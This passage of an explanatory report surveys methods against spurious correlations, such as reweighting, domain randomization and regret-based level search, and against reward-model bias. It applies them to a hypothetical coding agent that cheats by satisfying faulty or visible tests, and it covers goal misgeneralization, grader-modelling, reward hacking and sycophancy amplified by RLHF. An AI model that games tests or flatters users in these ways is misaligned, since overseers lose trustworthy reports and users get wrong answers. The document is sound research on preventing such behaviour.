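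Retraining only the last layer has limits. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical images it could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations. In another of Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, each image had the shape of one object and the texture of another. A standard network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

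### Large pretrained models

Pretraining helps models use counterexamples but does not remove the need for them. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that models such as BERT were more robust because they generalized from a small number of counterexamples. When counterexamples were very scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

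Evidence on larger models is mixed. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on examples of many kinds of spurious correlation. Adding more kinds improved both models' performance on kinds they had not seen but worsened it on ordinary images. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of examples had a spurious pattern. At 90%, accuracy on arithmetic problems hardly fell, and sometimes rose, but accuracy on questions about documents fell sharply when 90% of the training answers were "no answer". Larger models may have been more robust, but the results were inconclusive. Because the study tested only two levels, it can't show how rare counterexamples can become before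 a model stops learning from them.

Designers who have no group labels can sometimes reduce a model's preference for prominent features. Training a new last layer with a penalty on large weights favors features that vary a lot between examples, because a small weight on them is enough to change the prediction. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, removed this advantage by transforming the features so that they were uncorrelated and varied equally. Worst-group accuracy rose by 13.5 points on Waterbirds but did not change significantly on MNLI, where the spurious feature may not be especially prominent.

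### Twenty decorrelated episodes in a thousand

None of these studies trained an agent by reinforcement learning, so applying their results to the coding agent is an inference. Suppose 20 of the agent's 1,000 training episodes are decorrelated. In each, the visible tests contain a wrong expected value, and the reward comes from a hidden check. Suppose also that in 30 of the other 980 episodes, the task is too hard for the agent to solve honestly but easy to cheat on.

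An agent that does whatever passes the visible tests earns 30 rewards that an honest agent misses and misses 20 that the honest agent earns, so it still earns 10 more in total. Counting each decorrelated episode ten times would reverse this, because the cheating agent would then lose 200 and gain 30. But an agent that cheats except where it recognizes a planted fault earns all of these rewards, whatever the weights. It resembles the network that memorizes 56 waterbirds and uses the background for the rest.

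How easily the agent can learn such exceptions probably depends on how the designers add weight. Replaying the same 20 tasks gives it more chances to memorize them, so 200 different tasks should work better than 20 tasks repeated ten times. The SpuriVerse result is another reason to vary the kind of fault, although the agent may still learn to recognize planted faults in general. (Experiments with game-playing agents bear on how rare such episodes can be.)

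Extra weight can also fail because an agent learns only from what it tries, whereas a classifier learns the right answer from every labeled example. If the agent changes its function to satisfy the faulty test in every attempt, every attempt earns 0. No attempt is then better than average, so there is nothing to reinforce, however much weight the episode has. The designers would have to start with tests so obviously faulty that the agent sometimes ignores them.

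Just Train Twice would be risky here because it assumes that the training labels are right, but the ordinary reward treats a correct program as an error when it fails a faulty test. Repeating these "errors" would push the agent harder toward satisfying faulty tests. The designers would first need trusted checks to find the real errors. Group DRO has a similar weakness, because if the hidden checks for one kind of fault were wrong, examples with that fault would keep receiving low rewards and be given more and more weight.

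The results on last-layer retraining make a late phase of balanced episodes look more promising. A language model that can write a correct leap-year rule presumably already represents much of what distinguishes a working program from a broken one, so a short final phase might be enough to make it act on the difference. A similar approach has worked in supervised learning. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, fine-tuned language models on a full dataset, then again on only the examples the models had forgotten during training or never learned. These tended to be counterexamples, and the second round substantially improved performance on data where the shortcut failed.

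The analogy is loose, though. Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the old last layer, whereas a late phase of reinforcement learning would start from the agent's existing habits. An agent's last layer also determines the next piece of text, and there may be no single place where the model weighs test results against correctness.

Full balance would probably go too far as well. If visible tests were wrong in half of the final episodes, the agent would learn that they carry no information, even though they are nearly always right in ordinary work. Retraining on balanced groups had a milder effect of this kind on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. A better final phase would include more valid tests, but no experiment described here shows what the proportion should be.

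Designers could at least test the agent on new tasks with the same kinds of planted fault, to check whether it had learned a rule or memorized 20 exceptions. With standard settings, the ordinary Waterbirds network classified 100% of its worst group correctly in training and 60% in testing. A similar gap between the agent's 20 training tasks and the new ones would suggest that it had memorized the training tasks.

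## Randomizing environments and searching for the cases that matter

Giving counterexamples more weight helps only if the training data contain some. When the data come from a simulator, designers can create counterexamples by varying the environment at random or by searching for versions of it that the agent handles badly. Domain randomization, which means training across many randomly varied versions of an environment, became popular in robotics, where practice on real machines is slow and sometimes dangerous, and simulators never match reality exactly.

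### Checkered tables and a robot hand

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, using only simulated scenes. They did not try to make the scenes realistic. They varied the lighting, the camera's position, the number of irrelevant objects on the table, and the textures of the table, the floor, the robot and every object. Each texture was a random color, a blend of two colors or a checker pattern. They hoped that with enough variety, a real table would look like another variation to the networks. The networks located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, and a robot guided by two of them picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

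*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains why domain randomization works. An image can depend on both relevant properties, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture. If the right answer is independent of the irrelevant properties, training favors predictions that ignore them. Designers can create this independence in a simulator for any factor they think to vary.

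It does nothing for other factors. The table shows the average error on real images, in centimeters, when Tobin and colleagues left out parts of the randomization.

| Training | Object alone | Other objects present | Object partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No irrelevant objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

A network trained without irrelevant objects in the scene did nearly as well as the full version on a bare table, but its error was four times as large on a cluttered one. Training with random textures and lighting was not enough to make it ignore clutter.

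*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) applied the same approach to a harder problem. Without randomization, the vision network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and by 129° on the real robot. Randomization raised the error in simulation to 7° but reduced it to 8° on the real robot.

They also randomized the simulator's physics, including friction, gravity and the size of the cube. Choosing the ranges by hand had taken months of tuning, so they automated it. Their algorithm starts with a single environment. It repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there, then widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly. On the simpler task of turning a block, a policy trained this way averaged 13.3 turns in a row on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for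 a policy trained for the same time with hand-picked ranges. After months of training, the best policy succeeded in 60% of attempts to solve a Rubik's cube that needed 15 face rotations, and in 20% of attempts to solve one that needed 26.

Unlike texture, friction affects which finger movements work. A policy that ignored friction would do badly, and this policy had a memory, so it learned to infer the physics as it went. Its first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones. When the researchers wiped its memory or changed the physics partway through, it slowed down and then recovered. A small network could predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy. An agent trained with randomization therefore learns to ignore a factor that doesn't affect which actions earn reward, and may learn to infer one that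 does.

### The coin at the end of the level

Randomizing the wrong factors can leave an agent with the wrong goal. The standard example uses CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many as its designers like.

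Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels that varied in layout and obstacles but always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent competently pursues a proxy goal in situations that training did not cover. The reward was correct throughout, because the agent received it only for reaching the coin, but during training running right worked as well as seeking the coin.

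The agent still picked up many of the moved coins because they lay in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared it with an agent that could not see the coin, and the original agent did only somewhat better. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. *CoinRun* suggests that even this small gap may exist because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

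Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that when coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect them anywhere in the level. Mazes, however, needed wider variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear in an increasingly large region around that corner. The mouse kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

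In another maze, the agent had to reach a yellow line in a random position. Position therefore couldn't serve as a proxy, but color and shape still always went together. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, matching the original line's color rather than its shape. It's hard to know in advance which feature an agent will prefer. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents on objects of different shapes and colors and found that shape usually mattered more.

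Looking inside the agent may not settle what its goal is. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 cases. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall and the actor to move right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

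### Distinguishing levels and regret

The 2% result raises the question of how rare the informative levels can be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this mathematically and in experiments.

They consider an environment with many levels, a true goal and a proxy goal. V(π; θ) is the average return, or total discounted reward, that policy π earns in level θ under the true goal. The policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible return in that level:

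G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has regret above some constant C on the true goal. An ordinary CoinRun level is non-distinguishing, while most levels with the coin moved from its usual place are distinguishing.

The words "at least one" matter for the coding agent. If the proxy is passing the visible tests, both kinds of decorrelated calendar task, with the faulty February test or with thin tests, are distinguishing. But with thin tests, an agent could aim only to pass and never lose reward, because a correct program also passes them.

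### Why rare levels are not enough for ordinary training

Domain randomization maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Suppose a share α of the training levels and a share β of the levels in use are distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so assume it may stop at any policy within ε of the best average return. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy on the levels in use and falls short of the best true return there by more than βC.

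To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues construct a policy that pursues the proxy in every level and, in distinguishing levels, does so in a way that harms the true goal. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In use, it loses more than C in a share β of levels. With α = 1%, β = 90% and C = 0.5, the average loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in use.

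The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy. Whether it does depends on what the network finds easy to learn.

An alternative is to choose the training levels according to the policy's weaknesses. An adversary, here an algorithm that selects levels, looks for the distribution Λ on which the current policy has the most regret. The policy is then trained to reduce that regret:

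minimize max_Λ G(π; Λ) over π

By Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns within ε of the best true return in use, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training distribution. A policy that can see which level it is in could, in principle, act perfectly in all of them, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of it has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The adversary could have chosen the distribution of levels found in use, so the policy's regret in use is also at most ε.

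This guarantee holds only if the levels found in use are among those the adversary can choose and the adversary finds the worst ones. A somewhat weaker adversary gives a proportionally weaker guarantee. The policy must also be able to tell apart levels that require different actions. If two such levels look identical, even the best policy has some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

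Selecting levels for low return instead of high regret doesn't work, because return is lowest in levels that no policy can solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze, about 80% of the adversary's levels were typically unsolvable, and the trained policies did badly even in ordinary levels. An unsolvable level has zero regret, because even the best possible policy earns nothing there.

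### Three grid worlds

They tested both approaches in three simple worlds, each seen from above on a 15-by-15 grid.

| World | Reward for | Proxy | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | Cheese is in the corner | Cheese can be anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese is on the dish | Cheese and dish are apart |
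| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collecting keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The classification is approximate in places. For example, if all ten keys lie on the way to the chests, collecting them requires no detour. Distinguishing levels made up 0.001% to 10% of the training levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The main tests used distinguishing levels, and further tests used non-distinguishing ones.

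With domain randomization, agents pursued the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. Even the agents that pursued the wrong goal did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they competently headed for the corner or the dish.

These thresholds and the 2% in CoinRun don't apply to every setup. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input showed each position once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low shares. For a coding agent, a failing test is probably a much more prominent signal than a subtle conflict with the task description, so the threshold could be high.

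Training domain randomization for longer helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, it gradually learned the right goal after 200 million steps. When the share was lower, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

### Two ways to search for levels

The regret-based methods differed in how the adversary found its levels. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. Sometimes it draws new levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the policy's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates. At other times it trains the policy on levels from the collection and updates their estimates. A distinguishing level where the policy does badly stays in the collection and is replayed repeatedly, even if only one level in a thousand is distinguishing.

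PLR can replay a distinguishing level only after one has turned up. ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) also makes altered copies of the levels it trains on, for example by moving walls or the mouse's starting position, and keeps the copies with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, these edits could make many distinguishing levels from an existing one, but none from an ordinary level.

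In Cheese in the Corner, both regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed 10%. ACCEL did best when it had exact regret values. It was then robust in all three worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time for the same number of training steps, because they need extra attempts to estimate regret.

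Regret can be calculated exactly only when a program can compute the best possible return. For Keys and Chests, this meant comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in every level. The practical alternative is to subtract the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. An agent that collects all ten keys before opening the last chest may never find the faster route. Its best return so far is then close to its usual one, so the estimated regret is near zero even though the true regret is high, and the adversary selects other levels. These errors affected PLR less, apparently because it doesn't edit levels and so can't create more of the misleading ones.

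Estimating regret is still an open problem. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes estimates that direct training toward levels where the agent does badly because of bad luck, or away from informative levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes averaging an estimate over all the states in an episode instead of computing it only at the starting state, and reports better results.

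Search helps only if it can reach distinguishing levels. When the training levels included none, PLR and the main version of ACCEL had nothing to amplify. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere did prevent goal misgeneralization, because it created distinguishing levels itself. So the designers don't have to know which proxy the agent has learned, but they do need a generator that can vary the factor in question.

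### The reward has to be right where it matters

All these results assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. This is easy to arrange in a game, where the cheese gives the same reward wherever it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

Suppose designers run a regret-seeking adversary on coding tasks and use the visible tests as the reward. In the task with the faulty February test, an honest agent earns 0, while the best possible return is 1. Its regret is therefore 1, so the adversary selects more tasks like this one. Because the reward is wrong, the search efficiently trains the agent to cheat by satisfying faulty tests.

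Occasional random errors do much less harm. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a language model with about a billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Accuracy on a validation set was 51.7% with an exact grader and 51.6% with one that gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. Training with a grader that checked only the answer's format led to well-formatted answers 97% of the time, but only about a third of the gain in accuracy. A trusted check for decorrelated episodes can therefore probably tolerate some random noise. It can't tolerate consistent errors about one kind of task, because the adversary, like group DRO, would concentrate on that kind. Even a perfect check can't distinguish an agent that works out what is being rewarded from one that wants the program to work, because both earn the same reward.

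### Randomizing tests and graders

In coding, a "level" consists of a task, the visible tests, the agent's access to them and the check that sets the reward. Designers could randomize any of these, but only some variations would produce distinguishing levels.

Designers could start with tests that have known errors. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses such tests to measure cheating, though not to train agents. It alters unit tests so that they contradict the task description. *EPISTEME* (2026) explains that one version contains a single wrong expected value, and another contains two tests that expect different results for the same input. No program that follows the description can pass, so the right response is to report the faulty test. For training, designers would also have to reward that response and mix in valid tests so that the agent doesn't learn to report every failure.

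Another option is to vary the agent's access to the tests. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to near zero but also hurt performance on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write special cases for the tested inputs. Hiding the tests in a random half of training episodes would make the agent practice without them. But if passing visible tests still earns the reward, the agent can learn to work from the description when the tests are hidden and tailor its program to them when they are visible.

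Randomizing the graders could backfire. A grader that sets the reward is more like friction than texture, because the best action depends on it. The robot hand learned to infer the friction, and a capable language model might learn to infer which grader is scoring it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models have already reasoned, unprompted, about what the grader would reward.

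No published experiment seems to randomize graders during training and then test what the agent has learned to pursue. The closest thing is a forum comment by Maxime Riché of the Center on Long-Term Risk, relaying a conversation about unpublished work at Apollo Research. Models trained on diverse graders reportedly learned to reason about the grader, while those trained on less varied graders hacked the reward without mentioning it. Riché's explanation is that modeling graders in general takes less learning than finding a separate trick for each one. This account is secondhand and could be wrong, but it is what one would expect from the robot hand.

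Designers can avoid rewarding this kind of inference by varying the visible grader while basing the reward on the same trusted standard. One episode might show a strict set of tests, another an incomplete one, and a third a language model that gives long explanations higher scores, but the reward would always depend only on whether the program works. The visible grader's identity would then be more like a randomized texture. It would still provide some information, because tests are usually right, but satisfying a particular grader would not itself increase the reward.

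### Searching for exploits in coding tasks

Developers who wait for an agent to discover flaws during training can miss many of them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes coding agents that passed tests by finding a published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. A search for exploits uncovered many that had not appeared during training and that existing cleanup procedures had missed. Developers normally close such loopholes, but they could also leave some open in training tasks and reward only honest solutions, which would make those tasks distinguishing levels.

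Regret can be easier to measure in coding tasks than in Keys and Chests. If the designers have a reference solution that passes the trusted check, they know the best possible reward is 1 and don't have to estimate it from the agent's attempts. Even an agent that has never ignored the faulty February test then has a measured regret of 1. As with extra weight, though, selecting the task helps only if the agent sometimes tries an honest solution.

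Regret alone would also select tasks that are too hard for the agent. The grid worlds largely avoided this problem because the agents could learn to solve most levels. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, since an honest attempt may contain a bug. Designers could compare two versions of the same task. If the agent writes a working program in 90% of attempts when the visible tests are valid and in 20% when one is faulty, the faulty test accounts for the 70-point difference. A task with 5% success in both versions is just difficult, and repeating it would teach the agent little about faulty tests.

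The timing of these tasks may also matter. Brown and Young trained agents to seek one object and then another, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, such as their shape, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. By analogy, an agent that has spent most of its training learning to pass tests may be slow to learn anything else from a late phase in which passing tests still usually earns reward. The analogy is imperfect, because the second stage of the runs behind this finding contained only the new object, so the agent never lost reward by pursuing the old one, whereas an agent that follows a faulty test in a decorrelated episode does. Still, the result is a reason to include decorrelated episodes from the beginning, as Langosco and colleagues did with their randomly placed coins, instead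 of saving them all for a final phase.

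## Removing spurious preferences from a learned reward model

Many tasks, such as writing a clear explanation or a tactful reply, can't be graded with unit tests, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. A reward model can pick up spurious features, just as a review classifier can. Researchers have tried to remove them with the methods described so far, and this is the most direct use of those methods in reinforcement learning to date.

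### How length and agreement get into the reward

People find it easier to compare two answers than to give one answer a score. Developers therefore collect prompts with two responses each and record which response a rater preferred. The Bradley-Terry model links these choices to scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the reward model's score. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when y₁ scores 1 point higher, and 88% when it scores 2 points higher. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where the rater preferred y_w to y_l.

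This loss doesn't distinguish good reasons for a preference from bad ones. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the longer response wins 80% of comparisons, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting words. If the model has no other information, the best fit scores the longer response higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. In their 700,000 training comparisons, the longer response won about 60% of the time.

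Raters also have biases of their own, such as a liking for answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a mild bias grows. Suppose raters choose an answer that endorses the user's mistake over one that corrects it in 60% of comparisons. The fitted reward then favors agreement by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the ideal result is

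new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × exp(β r(x, y))

where β is the strength of the optimization. With β = 5, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6. If the original model agreed with the mistake 20% of the time, the new one does so about two thirds of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. They wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement with the mistake became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less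 common on the others.

Newer reward models have such biases too, though not always in the expected direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 170 words, wrong answers of about 180 and wordy correct answers of about 480. An older model favored the wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalized wordy answers and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

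### Adding comparisons that break the pattern

Liu and colleagues' remedy doesn't require editing any responses. For each prompt, they borrow four responses from two other prompts. This produces eight comparisons in which one of the prompt's own responses beats a borrowed one, and six in which two borrowed responses tie. Suppose bold type appears in 80% of preferred responses and 40% of rejected ones. In the eight comparisons with a winner, it appears in 60% of both winners and losers, so it no longer helps predict which response wins. The same holds for any other feature of the responses, including ones nobody has noticed.

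Most of the new comparisons are easy, so Liu and colleagues kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's prediction was clearly off. They added these to the originals and trained Gemma 2 9B on the resulting 2.4 million examples. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers first, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

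The repaired model was also better at choosing the best of 64 responses. After an adjustment for length, its choices beat GPT-4's answers 62.8% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the ordinary model's choices. They were also about 40% shorter than the ordinary model's. Liu and colleagues then trained language models on the best and worst responses according to each reward model. The repair raised the adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%, but the unadjusted rate only from 41.1% to 43.3%, so much of the improvement came from doing about as well with shorter answers.

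Responses borrowed from other prompts can't do much about sycophancy, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt. A borrowed response neither endorses nor corrects the mistake in this user's prompt.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* makes finer changes with Crome, a method that applies counterfactual augmentation to preferences. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of those qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

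An edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so these pairs alone could teach the reward model to like length. Crome therefore also presents pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them ties. The loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores, and it is smallest when Δ is zero. Neither answer is any use for the unrelated question, so the reward model learns to give no credit for length alone. Nobody has to list the spurious features, although the editing model does have to know what makes an answer good.

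The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, for reward models that the Crome researchers trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset.

| Base model | Ordinary training | Borrowed responses (RRM) | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |

Crome's largest and most consistent gains over RRM were in safety and reasoning. With Qwen, it did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions. Using a weaker editing model, Gemma 3 27B, reduced the gains but did not eliminate them.

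*reWordBench* (2025) is a harder test that paraphrases or reformats RewardBench's inputs in ways that should not affect the ranking. The best reward models on RewardBench were all brittle. With Gemma 2 9B, Crome beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but its accuracy was still about 20% lower than on RewardBench, compared with about 22% lower for RRM.

Crome also tests best-of-N selection, with GPT-4 as the judge. With 4 candidates, the response chosen by Crome's reward model beat the ordinary model's choice in 28% of comparisons and lost in 14%. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. Excluding ties, Crome won about two thirds of the time in both cases, so its advantage neither shrank nor grew with more selection. Selecting from 32 responses is mild optimization pressure compared with reinforcement learning.

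### Removing a feature from the score

If designers can identify a nuisance feature, they can penalize the reward model for depending on it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorted responses into bins, for example by length, and applied the marginal and conditional penalties of Veitch and colleagues to the scores. Here the conditional penalty compares responses only within the preferred group or within the rejected group.

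To test both penalties on sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. They then trained Llama 3 8B by reinforcement learning against each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%.

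These figures overstate the improvement somewhat, because a model that used the phrase in 49 of 50 responses would count as fixed on that prompt. The user in these prompts also always suggests the correct answer, so the test measures a verbal habit more than a willingness to endorse mistakes.

Other tests had mixed results. Wang and colleagues built a set of film reviews in which all the positive ones mentioned a particular topic, such as music. The conditional penalty reduced the resulting bias from 13.5 to 2.9 on their scale, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74.0% to 55.7%. The marginal penalty raised accuracy on those reviews to 88.4% but reduced the bias only to 9.5.

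A different approach tries to separate the features without naming them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose CausalRM, which splits the network's internal summary of a response into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512:

1. A reward head computes the score from the causal part alone.
2. A second head tries to predict the rater's preference from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.
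3. A decoder reconstructs the original summary from both parts, so that the network can't simply discard information.
4. An information penalty on each part discourages it from storing more than it needs.

This procedure can't guarantee that the "causal" and "non-causal" parts fit their names. The second step removes from the non-causal part anything that predicts preferences. A spurious phrase that marks the preferred response in 80% of pairs predicts preferences very well, so by that logic it belongs in the causal part.

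A planted phrase nonetheless lowered CausalRM's average accuracy by only 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reward model. The information penalties seem to matter most. Removing them lowered accuracy on this test from 70.6% to 46.0%, while removing the second head lowered it only to 67.3%.

Designers can also repair a trained reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues averaged a model's activations over wordy answers and over concise ones, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction p. They replaced each activation vector h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the component along p. This method reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, with no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It was less effective against sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles, probably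 because no single direction captures them. *HARVE* (2026) removes several directions at once from the final scoring layer, and reports better resistance to reward hacking in eight reward models.

### What optimization finds

Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor measure of rare flaws. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain an odd phrase to which the reward model always gives its highest score. Only about 2% of random pairs include such a response, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. But the highest-scoring of 64 responses will contain the phrase 47% of the time, since 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47. Reinforcement learning can raise that rate further, because the model learns to produce the phrase. Training a policy against a reward model in effect searches for whatever scores highest, including any flaw that a repair has missed.

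Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments show how much the results of the two tests can differ. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning against four reward models. GoalRM learns to represent the goal a response should reach, and InfoRM uses an information penalty without splitting the representation. In the table of percentages, the first two numeric columns cover benchmarks similar to the training data, and the last two cover five others.

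| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy, similar | Policy's correct answers, similar | Reward model's accuracy, other | Policy's correct answers, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9 | – | 80.0 |
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 67.8 | 83.0 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 72.5 | 82.2 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 | 82.5 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 | 85.6 | 89.6 |

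InfoRM was less than two points behind the ordinary reward model on fixed comparisons, but the policy trained against it did far worse than before training. That policy often stopped partway through its solutions or left out the required format for the final answer, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect missing answers more than bad mathematics. Whatever the cause, the fixed comparisons did not predict the drop. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found a similar gap with reward models that grade each step of a solution, where policies earned nearly perfect scores while their true accuracy stagnated.

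Several reward models might catch each other's mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, varying only the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. Their accuracies on held-out comparisons of summaries and of chat responses were almost identical, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

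In best-of-N selection for summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the original model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of five reward models that shared their pretraining, and 90% with the average of five pretrained separately.

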